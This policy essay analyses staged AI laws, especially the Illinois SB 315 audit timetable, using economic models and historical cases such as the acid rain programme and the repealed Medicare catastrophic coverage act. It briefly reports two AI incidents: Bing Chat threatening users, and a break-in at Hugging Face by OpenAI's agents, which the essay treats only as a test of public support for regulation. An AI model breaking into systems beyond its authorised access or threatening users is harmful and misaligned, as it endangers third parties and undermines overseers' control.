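Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53.

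| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Large developers register with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of running the scheme. All frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. |
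| January 1, 2029 | The agency publishes the first of its annual reports, with any changes to the law that it recommends. |

A developer that becomes large after the audits have started has 90 days before it must be audited. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and met the law's publication requirements, but not whether the precautions in the framework are good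 enough.

The audits will begin in 2028 unless a new act, a court order or federal preemption stops them. A developer may satisfy the Illinois rules by following a federal law, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers therefore could not avoid the audits by following a federal law that required only disclosure, although Congress could still override the state law.

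LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Amendments had delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and addressed concerns raised by Senate Republicans and Anthropic, among others. California's audits were abandoned despite having an even later date, meant to give an auditing industry time to grow, so a distant date is evidently not enough to win acceptance.

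The penalties are the weakest part of the Illinois law. A developer that skips an audit faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024 and found broad agreement that the durability of AI rules depends more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. Very few of the experts came from industry, but their view fits Illinois, where the law fixes the date when audits become compulsory but their effect will depend on how the attorney general enforces them.

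### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature does nothing, the rule lapses, whereas a duty with a starting date takes effect. Ojanen and colleagues mention sunset clauses among the experimental methods that can help a law keep up with technology. The political drawback is that supporters have to win two votes, while opponents who lose the first can wait for the second.

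A sunset clause can still protect a later stage if it applies to something that those who might block that stage want to keep. For example, a renewable licence or a national rulebook could lapse unless audits follow. If the clause applied instead to developers' disclosure duties, developers could benefit by letting those duties expire.

### How much a fixed date is worth

A later legislature can amend almost anything that an earlier one enacted, so a date in a statute only changes which side has to assemble a majority. To illustrate how much this helps, suppose that in each legislative session supporters of a later stage have a 30 per cent chance of being able to pass a bill, opponents have a 20 per cent chance, and there is a 50 per cent chance that neither side can.

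| Sessions before the stage is due | Chance it is law, if already enacted | Chance it is law, if only promised | Advantage of enacting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 2 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 4 | 63% | 56% | 6 points |

With one legislative session left, a later stage that is already enacted survives unless opponents pass a bill to repeal it, while one that is only promised fails unless supporters pass a bill to enact it. Over more sessions, each side gets more chances to reverse the other, so the starting position matters less. Enacting the stage in advance raises its chance of being in force by the chance of deadlock in one session, raised to the power of the number of sessions. If the chance of deadlock is 50 per cent, the advantage after two sessions is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. If it is 90 per cent, the advantage after four sessions is still about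 66 points. Fixing a stage in advance therefore helps most in a legislature that rarely passes anything, such as the US Congress, and least where one party can easily amend the law. These figures are only a guide because they treat sessions as independent, and real majorities often last for several.

A long wait has another disadvantage that the example leaves out. Until the duty starts, opponents can point to its estimated cost, while supporters have no results to show. Opponents also know the start date, so they can plan when to concentrate their lobbying. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI only weeks before they were due. By contrast, the US set out both phases of its acid rain programme in a single 1990 statute and carried them out.

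### How evidence could justify dropping a stage

A fixed date protects a mistaken duty as well as a useful one. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the risk of exploding boilers. They argue that governments should expect to revise AI rules as they learn, and that institutions tend to keep rules even when evidence suggests they should change. Anyone judging a decision to drop a stage therefore needs to know what evidence would justify it.

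Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove harmful. Nobody knows at the start whether it will, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only if

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck,

where μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt.

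In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, the harm would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors could not switch back. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are hugely uncertain.

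On the same numbers, a first stage without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety. Two years without one lower the estimated chance of harm from 20 per cent to 18.4 per cent, and after 20 years it is still 8.4 per cent.

One recommended policy is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar high-risk sectors until the danger looks small enough. Most staged AI laws work in the opposite order, starting light and becoming stricter. The industry has a reason to produce evidence of safety if it could lift a ban, but is better off without research into the risks if the findings might tighten a light law.

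Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about harm as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning", and it suits harms that researchers can find by testing a product. Other harms appear only in use, so regulators learn nothing about them by delaying adoption. A social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short trial and still change people's behaviour once millions use it.

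Suppose there are two periods. In each, full use of a system brings a benefit of 1 and, if the system is harmful, damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 35 per cent. If use could reveal nothing about harm, a regulator would forbid the system, because the expected net benefit of full use in each period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and half use has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. The regulator allows full use in the second period unless harm has been revealed. The table gives the expected total over both periods, using Gans's set-up with these invented numbers.

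| Use in the first period | If use can be reversed | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| Full | 0.60 | −0.10 |

If the regulator can withdraw the system, full use is best, because it loses 0.05 at first and then has a 65 per cent chance of gaining 1. If any use that has started must continue, half use is better. More generally, Gans finds that when only use reveals harm and adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder.

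The reasoning in both papers applies to some extent to the adoption of laws, though neither paper is about that. Running audits is the only way to find out whether they catch faults. A legislature can end audits fairly easily if they prove useless, but a developer that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot recall them. When the evidence is unclear, that difference favours starting the later stage over dropping it.

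### A test for a justified stop

Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, *B* the harm that the later stage would prevent if so, and *K* the stage's total cost to everyone. The stage is worth having if *q* × *B* is greater than *K*. Now let *s* be the chance that the first stage would have revealed a real danger. If it has revealed nothing, the chance that the danger is real falls to

q(1 − s) ÷ (1 − qs).

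Suppose *q* is 20 per cent, *B* is 100 and *K* is 10, so the stage is worth having as long as the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If the first stage had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the danger if it existed, a quiet result lowers *q* to 18.4 per cent, and the legislature should still go ahead. A quiet result justifies stopping only if that chance was at least 56 per cent. Evidence that the later stage would cost more than expected, or prevent less harm, can also justify stopping.

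This gives four questions to ask when someone proposes to drop a later stage:

1. Did people learn the reason for stopping after the law passed, or did they already know it?
2. Could the first stage have produced evidence in favour of continuing?
3. Do the total costs now exceed the total benefits, or only the costs to those who would pay?
4. Can people with no stake in the outcome check the evidence?

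If the objection is old and the evidence has not changed, the most likely explanation is that those who would pay for the later stage have become strong enough to stop it. A company's argument can still be sound, because companies often know the most about costs, but the company should have to show its figures.

The argument from the Commission's own researchers for raising the EU's compute threshold could pass the test, because experience can show whether older models pose a systemic risk and outsiders can check the results. The other argument, that a higher threshold would spare French and German firms, fails because legislators knew from the start that the law would cost such firms money. California's decision to drop its audits fails on the first question, since legislators made it before the first stage had begun.

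A shortage of competent auditors would be a reason to postpone audits but not to abolish them. Illinois may have to choose between the two in 2027. The state agency's first report is due a year after the audits begin, so legislators who want to cancel them beforehand will have no official review to rely on. A law could require the report before the later stage starts. It could also let the stage begin automatically unless the agency finds, under criteria written into the law, that the stage is no longer worth its cost.

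## Building support between the stages

Even if the statute sets a date for a later stage, that stage needs enough political support to survive until then. One way to maintain support is to compensate those who lost out in the first stage. Whether this works depends on whether they expect the compensation to last.

### When losers stop expecting to be paid

Reforms often stop even when they are going well. Jain and Mukand (2004), in *Public Opinion and the Dynamics of Reform*, suggest that they stop because early success changes who holds power. If the people gaining power are unlikely to share their gains, those who have not yet benefited turn against the reform.

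*Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) develops this idea in a two-stage model. After each stage, the majority elects a government that decides how much of the winners' gains to share with the losers. After the first stage, the government also decides whether to go on to the second. No government can commit the next one to keep paying the losers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 interests either gains 10 or loses 5 from stage one. If stage two goes ahead, winners end up 15 above where they started and losers 10 below. Each stage-one loser has a one-in-four chance of becoming a winner in stage two. When losers are the majority, they share all gains and losses equally, and when winners are the majority, they share nothing.

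| Winners after stage one | Winners after stage two | Loser's result if reform stops | Loser's expected result if it continues | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | −2 | 0 | Losers vote to continue |
| 40 | 55 | +1 | −3.75 | Losers vote to stop |
| 60 | 70 | −5 | −3.75 | Winners vote to continue |

In the middle row, the 60 losers still control the government, so equal sharing leaves each of them with +1. Stage two would create 15 more winners, who would form a majority with the first 40 and end the sharing. The losers therefore stop the reform, although finishing it would raise the total gain from 100 to 375. Without compensation, the same losers would vote to continue, because −3.75 is better than −5.

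Moderate success is therefore more dangerous than a poor start or a very good one. The losers here are protecting their power to claim a share. They do not doubt the second stage, unlike the unsure voters in the critical share calculation.

Opinion in several countries fits this account. In Peru in the 1990s, opposition to economic reform rose when output rose, and in Argentina, higher average wages reduced support for further reform. In Mexico, by contrast, support for reform rose and fell with the economy, but Jain and colleagues point out that the ruling party was so secure that few people feared a new government would break its promises. Fear of losing compensation is not the only possible explanation. The political scientist Susan Stokes, who studied several of these cases, suggested that some voters expected conditions to get worse before they got better, and so took early improvement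 as a bad sign.

### Why a greater capacity to pay can backfire

In the middle row of the table, the ability to compensate losers hinders reform, although it would seem to help any reform. If the government can close less than about 21 per cent of the gap between each interest's result and the average, stopping leaves each loser worse off than −3.75, so the losers vote to continue. The more the government can pay, the more they stand to lose by giving up control.

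The effect reverses if stage two creates few new winners. Suppose each loser's chance of becoming a winner is one in ten instead of one in four. The number of winners then rises from 40 to 46, and the losers keep control. With full sharing, finishing the reform gives everyone 1.5, compared with 1 for stopping, so the losers continue. If the government could close only half the gap, finishing would leave each loser at −3 on average and stopping at −2, so they would stop.

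Before offering compensation, a legislature needs to ask whether the next stage of regulation will take power away from the recipients. If it will, generous compensation may make them defend the current stage against the next one.

### Compliance help, safe harbours and exemptions

AI laws rarely tax winners to compensate losers. A legislature is more likely to offer help with compliance, a safe harbour (legal protection for firms that follow a specified practice) or an exemption. The model is about taxes and wages, so applying it to these measures is an inference, but it highlights how easily a later legislature could withdraw each one.

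Compliance help is easiest to withdraw when it needs new money every year. Suppose a state pays half of small developers' reporting costs and wants to require audits too, again paying half. Once the audits are law, a later legislature could cut the subsidy and keep the audits. Small developers who expect this will oppose audits even if they would accept subsidised ones. The legislature could reassure them by requiring audits of small developers only in years when the state pays its share. But opponents could then suspend those audits by blocking the funding.

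A safe harbour needs no yearly budget and lasts until someone repeals it, so a promise of one is easier to believe. The burden falls on people who could otherwise have sued. If a legislature gives developers full protection in exchange for disclosure, it will have nothing left to offer them for accepting audits, so it should hold some protection back for the second stage.

Exemptions are the most believable offer, because an exempt firm only needs the law to stay as it is. But they also reduce the number of firms the later stage covers. Suppose 45 interests support a widening step and 55 oppose it. If exempt firms then neither support nor oppose the step, the legislature must exempt 11 opponents to win by 45 to 44. If the legislature can instead make opponents better off under the law, it needs to convert only six to win by 51 to 49, and all six remain covered.

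Germany used exemptions to protect its renewable energy programme, which was funded by a surcharge on electricity users. Energy-intensive companies complained that the surcharge made them less competitive. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partly exempt, according to *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017). Many observers believe that the exemptions kept the programme going. But if those companies had paid nothing, everyone else would have paid a third more than with no exemptions to raise the same amount.

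Governments can sometimes end such concessions. Power companies initially received free permits under the EU's emissions trading system and later had to buy them at auction. An AI law could include an end date for an exemption, so that exempt firms would need new legislation to keep it.

### How climate policy created its own supporters

Climate policy also imposes costs on a few well-organised industries while spreading its benefits across the public. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first measures should therefore focus on creating new interest groups and winning over existing ones. Pahle and colleagues call tightening a policy "ratcheting up" and widening it "ratcheting out".

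From 2000, German law guaranteed renewable energy producers a fixed price and a connection to the grid. The large utilities were reluctant to change their business, so the law directed its benefits to new manufacturers and investors, who became its defenders. The law also helped make solar power cheaper, which reduced the cost of stricter targets. Germany first aimed for 20 per cent renewable electricity by 2020, later raised that target to 30 per cent and then added a target of at least 80 per cent by 2050. California raised its target from 20 to 33 per cent for 2020, and then to 50 per cent for 2030. The state's renewable energy companies helped defend its climate legislation against a ballot initiative in 2010.

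*Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes a similar order in California and the EU, where support for clean technology built interest groups before governments put a price on carbon. Subsidies can also create a lobby for an inefficient policy. The surcharge that funded Germany's subsidies rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, and the government responded to public criticism by changing how it set the subsidies.

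The order of policies is easier to document than its cause. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of sequences leading to carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But that pattern could arise simply because governments adopt the easiest policies first. Pahle and colleagues say a convincing causal case must show that a barrier existed, how an earlier policy weakened it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They acknowledge that this is very hard.

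A staged AI law is more like a carbon tax that starts low and rises than a series of different climate policies. In *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism*, Lilliestam, Eckardt and Bersalli (2025) examined all 19 national carbon taxes that began too low to reduce emissions much. They set the threshold at $25 a tonne in rich countries and $10 elsewhere. During their first five years, only three of the taxes, in Switzerland, France and Canada, mainly followed a plan to start low and rise. Finland, Iceland and Ireland adopted that approach 9 to 21 years after introducing their taxes. In 2023, 12 of the 19 taxes were still below the threshold.

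Most of the governments with low taxes mainly wanted revenue or international approval, so many of those taxes were not failed attempts at sequencing. From the start, all three early successes had a way to raise the tax. Switzerland's tax rose if emissions fell too slowly, and it passed the benchmark after two years. France's planned increases stopped after the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. Lilliestam and colleagues did not study the political bargaining behind the changes, and governments willing to schedule increases may have been more committed to begin with. Still, the study's results give more support to writing the later stage into the first law than to waiting for new supporters to demand it.

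### Auditors and developers as allies

Auditors and model evaluators are the closest equivalent to Germany's renewable energy companies, but they may remain a small group. If five large developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit, auditors would earn $10 million a year. Extending the audit requirement to 20 smaller developers at $1 million each would triple that. Auditors would therefore have a strong reason to support the extension, but not much money to lobby for it. They might also hesitate to campaign for stricter requirements that their five main customers oppose.

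Auditors would be more useful allies if they had many customers before the vote on the next stage and expected it to bring them much more work. A government could help by paying for evaluations and shared testing tools during stage one. If the tools halved the cost of an audit, developers would also have less reason to resist. The risk, as with renewable energy subsidies, is that auditors end up defending an outdated form of audit because they have built their businesses around it.

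Developers already covered by the law may also support extending it to their rivals. Suppose a covered developer loses business worth 3 a year to a rival without the same duties, and would win it back if the law covered both. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that a larger regulator will impose further duties costing it 10. The expected cost of those duties is 2, less than the 3 it would regain, so it supports the extension. If it put the chance at 40 per cent, the expected cost would be 4 and it would oppose the extension. Covered developers are therefore more likely to support an extension if the law clearly specifies what will happen to their own duties.

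Stages that tighten regulation need allies who can meet the stricter standard more cheaply than their rivals. In climate politics, *The Decarbonization Bargain* finds that a growing number of carbon-intensive industries that can decarbonise have allied with green groups, breaking up the old fossil-fuel coalition. But they allied to demand public spending, so their support for stricter rules without that money is less certain. In AI, a government could encourage voluntary audits during stage one by favouring audited developers when it buys AI systems. Those developers would then have paid much of the cost of preparing for audits before they became compulsory.

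### Disclosure produces evidence for later rules

Lawmakers often postpone AI rules because they lack evidence of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this lack of evidence can be a reason to act sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs the procedures developers follow. Uncertainty may justify postponing a ban on a type of model, but it is a reason to require risk assessments and incident reports, because these reduce the uncertainty. The paper lists 15 process measures, including model registration and whistleblower protection.

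Companies have reasons not to provide this information voluntarily. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft worked to fix the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also warn companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks makes it harder to follow that advice.

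Some in the industry fear that disclosure could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that disclosure does not make later rules inevitable, since policymakers would still have to find the evidence persuasive. They add that a democratic society should not be kept from information about the products it uses. This is a good defence of disclosure, but a developer that expects its reports to justify the next stage still has a reason to oppose disclosure or to write reports that reveal little.

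A legislature can give developers less reason to file vague reports by specifying the facts it wants, such as how many serious safety tests a model failed and what the developer changed afterwards. It can also point out that the case for stricter duties will be weaker if a thorough first stage finds no serious problems, which should appeal to developers that are confident in their safety records.

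### What failed warnings cost

Supporters of a later stage also have to warn about harms that have not happened yet. Anton Leicht argued in Tech Policy Press in December 2024 that such warnings can damage their credibility. Advocates had used AI-assisted development of pathogens as a vivid example, and some policymakers concluded that the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. The advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested that the current risk was limited. Careful wording does not always prevent this, because people remember the frightening scenario without the qualifications.

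Even well-judged warnings will often fail to come true. If an advocate warns of ten harms that each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, on average nine will not happen. Opponents can then cite nine false alarms, although every estimate was right. Advocates can limit the damage by publishing a probability and time frame for each harm, and by saying openly when evidence lowers an estimate.

Leicht also expected the opponents of California's SB 1047 to organise faster the next time, since they already knew each other and their best arguments. Opposition did help remove the audits from SB 53. But the defeat of SB 1047 evidently did not prevent later laws, since SB 53 passed within a year of Leicht's article and the Illinois House approved compulsory audits in 2026 with no votes against.

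Leicht preferred to start by building government institutes that study AI safety. They meet less resistance than binding rules and can earn a reputation before legislators need their advice. Leicht acknowledged that the case for waiting is weaker if severe dangers might arrive suddenly, with no smaller harms beforehand as a warning.

### Public support and growing dependence

Surveys suggest that the public would support safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a proposal to measure the effect of each. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology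 firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, a rise from roughly 44 to 56 per cent. That was about four times the effect of choosing government over firms, or international over national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Political ideology made no clear difference, but people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others.

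On a separate scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. About 39 per cent of participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the experiment's results.

These answers show that politicians would not have to persuade a hostile public. They are weaker evidence that voters would defend a particular audit requirement, because the proposals mentioned neither audits nor costs. A voter can prefer safety in a survey and still care far more about other issues at an election.

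Public support may also change as people come to rely on AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become more visible as AI becomes part of the economy, military and daily life. Investors will have put money into data centres expecting progress to continue, and people may become attached to AI companions or value AI's medical benefits. Like Callander, Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence, but considers that influence reversible, whereas widespread dependence on AI is classed as difficult to reverse.

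Barnett mainly has in mind an international ban on training above a compute threshold, which is much stricter than most staged AI laws. A power to withdraw an AI system would be harder to introduce once hospitals depended on that system, whereas a yearly audit would let them keep using it. Legislators therefore have a reason to settle powers over widely used systems early, even if they leave routine reporting duties for later. Barnett also recognises that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI, so wider use may not increase support for the industry.

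### Whether incidents lead to new duties

Serious incidents could overcome some of these obstacles by making the danger visible. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found that people who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly. They compare this with nuclear power, where public attitudes have been highly sensitive to major events. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like a good test of whether major events affect support for AI laws in the same way.

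The timing makes the test less clear. The Illinois audit requirement became law in July, but legislators had already negotiated it, and there was no opposition in the House for the break-in to overcome. The FRONTIER Act reached House committees the same month, but its two lead sponsors had published an earlier federal draft in June. The break-in therefore does not explain the origin of either measure, though it may have influenced later votes or amendments. Showing that influence would require evidence that a legislator or company had opposed a particular duty before the break-in and changed position because of it.

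Supporters who hope to use an incident need a bill ready. If an incident raises support for a new duty from 50 to 65 per cent, and half of the remaining increase disappears every three months, support will stay above 60 per cent for less than two months. That is too little time to draft a law, consult on it and get it through committee. A later stage already in the statute does not face this deadline.

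Legislators also need to hear about incidents that cause little harm. A long period without a disaster can make people complacent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. If the first stage required developers to report more near misses than SB 53 does, supporters of stricter duties would have incidents to show legislators before anyone was hurt.

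## What happened to phased rules in other fields

Governments wrote staged rules long before AI, and some of those rules have reached their later stages. Four cases allow a rough check of the models. The US Congress planned a second phase for its acid rain rules and a five-year phase-in of new health benefits for pensioners, and the European Union planned successive waves of sustainability reporting. In the fourth case, American drug law became stricter through separate acts rather than scheduled stages.

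In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to American reforms after enactment, with cases that include farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. Patashnik argues, according to Brown University's summary, that reforms last when they break up the interests that used to control a policy. In *Why Local Adaptation Policies Can Facilitate Sustainable Progress to Mitigate Climate Change*, Patashnik writes that a law can do this in three ways: by weakening its opponents, handing later decisions to a different institution, or leading people to make investments they then want to protect. Patashnik considers the investments most important.

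### The acid rain programme

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to halve power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 21 states, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Acid Rain Program*. Phase II began in 2000 and capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year across about 3,200 units. These were nearly all the fossil-fuelled units in the continental United States (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

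The government gave owners free permits called allowances, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide. An owner who emitted less could sell the spare allowances or bank them for later years. According to a joint report by NOAA (the federal ocean and atmosphere agency) and other agencies, officials based a unit's allowances on the heat content of the fuel it used in 1985–87. They allowed 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units in Phase I, but no more than 1.2 pounds in Phase II. A unit with allowances for 50,000 tons in 1999 would therefore have received at most 24,000 in 2000. Phase II tightened the limits on existing participants and also brought in new ones, so it could have drawn opposition from both groups.

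Phase I showed that complying cost far less than owners had feared. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010), a campaign group, power companies had predicted $1,000 to $1,500 for each ton of sulphur dioxide cut, but the actual cost was $100 to $200 for most of the programme. Official estimates of the programme's yearly cost fell from $6 billion in 1990 to between $1 billion and $2 billion. *A fresh look at the benefits and costs* (Chestnut and Mills, 2005) put the cost at less than half the 1990 estimate, even with the rules on nitrogen oxides included.

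Owners of units outside Phase I could follow all this because allowances had a public price. One owner's low costs did not reduce the number of winning places left for others, as they would in the critical share calculation, so news of low costs improved the prospects of every owner still waiting.

Some of the savings were due to luck. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, and Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to that. Producers of high-sulphur coal were the obvious losers. Congress tried to limit their losses by encouraging power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, instead of switching to low-sulphur coal.

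Banking allowances gave some owners a financial interest in Phase II. An owner with 10,000 banked allowances at $150 each would have held $1.5 million worth. That price depended on allowances becoming scarcer in 2000, so the owner would have lost most of the value if Congress had cancelled the stricter phase. Another 182 units joined Phase I early, bringing more owners into the market before their own deadline.

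The Clean Air Act Amendments listed most of the Phase I units and set 2000 as the start of the stricter Phase II (Energy Information Administration, *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, 1997). Phase II would therefore begin unless Congress intervened. The law had also passed with large majorities in both parties, by 89 to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. Phase II began on time. Owners faced a fine of $2,000 for each ton of emissions they could not cover with allowances, and nearly all of them complied. Emissions fell to the level of the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

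### A third step that Congress had not scheduled

By the late 1990s there was a strong case for a lower cap, because researchers had found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were much more harmful to health than was understood in 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of $59–116 billion in yearly benefits from the programme, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. But the statute did not let the EPA change the cap in response to new evidence.

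President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in March 2005. Two months later the EPA tried to get the same result by regulation, requiring power stations in the affected states to hand over two extra allowances for every ton. Holders of allowances stood to gain from a stricter stage because they could carry their banked allowances into the new scheme, which helped raise the price at the EPA's annual auction from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005.

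In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule because the Clean Air Act did not permit unlimited trading between states. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stand until the EPA replaced it. But the replacement, issued in 2011, restricted trading so tightly that allowances sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

The scheduled and unscheduled steps concerned the same pollutant and largely the same companies, and the evidence for the unscheduled step was stronger. The programme is therefore a good argument for writing later stages into the first act, or at least for giving a regulator clear power to add them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because American environmental politics became much more partisan between the two steps.

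### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

In 1988 Congress voted to protect people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, against very large medical costs. The bill passed the House by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, according to California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic*, and President Reagan signed it on July 1.

*The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (Christensen and Kasten, 1988), sets out the Act's phases. Coverage for unlimited hospital care began in 1989. A limit on what patients paid towards doctors' bills would follow in 1990, and general coverage for prescription drugs in 1991, with Medicare's share of drug costs rising until 1993.

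Medicare members had to pay for all of it themselves. Most owed a new premium of $4 a month in 1989, rising to $10.20 by 1993. Those who owed at least $150 in federal income tax also paid a surtax of 15 per cent of their tax bill, up to $800 in 1989. A pensioner with a tax bill of $4,000 would pay $600 in surtax and $48 in premiums that year, while one who owed no tax would pay only $48. Christensen and Kasten expected 36 per cent of members to owe the surtax.

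Most members would have gained, but the gains were small and hard to notice. Moon (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, found that out-of-pocket costs would have fallen for the 70 per cent with the lowest incomes. Even with every phase in force, only about 22 per cent of all members would have received higher benefits in any one year, and more than 70 per cent already had private top-up insurance or help from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Allowing for that other cover, Christensen and Kasten estimated that the average member would receive $130 a year in extra benefits and pay $114 in extra premiums, a net gain of $16.

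An average that small can hide large losses. If the 30 per cent who lost were worse off by a hypothetical $200 each, the other 70 per cent would have needed to gain about $109 each to produce an average gain of $16. Each loser would have had almost twice as much at stake as each winner.

The timing made this worse. Only $1.3 billion of the $30.8 billion in new spending planned over five years, about 4 per cent, fell in the 1989 fiscal year, but the first surtax payments were due in April 1990, before drug cover began. Patashnik also stresses that members had to pay before most benefits arrived, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*.

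Legislators then learned that the surtax would raise more money than they had expected. The Pink Sheet's *Medicare Catastrophic Care Premiums May Be Reduced* reported that Senator Lloyd Bentsen had suggested cutting the 1989 maximum from $800 to $500 if new estimates confirmed the surplus. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider Medicare Catastrophic Benefits*, a senator said that committee members had received thousands of letters and that early estimates for the drug benefit had proved unreliable.

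The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act wrote every benefit and every payment into the statute, so all of them would take effect unless opponents won a majority in both houses to stop them. Opponents did so on November 22, 1989. Representative Waxman (1989), in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better*, observed that Congress repealed the act by about the same margin as it had passed it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the repeal came before the April payments and that anyone who had already paid part of the surtax got it back.

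The vote looks like Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, with near-unanimous support followed by repeal. But the losers in their example are a majority, and here they were probably about three members in ten. Judging by a simple count of winners and losers, one would have expected the act to survive. It failed because the people with the most to lose knew it and protested, and Moon traces the backlash to the size of the premium. Since the drug benefit had not started, its supporters had no satisfied users to counter the protests, and nobody found out what it would have cost.

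### Sustainability reporting in the European Union

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects and to have an outside auditor check the report. The first wave, which reported on the 2024 financial year, consisted mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. It included about 11,700 companies, according to CrowAgent, a firm that sells compliance software. A second wave was due to report on 2025 and would have added every company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees, according to the law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. Smaller listed companies were to follow.

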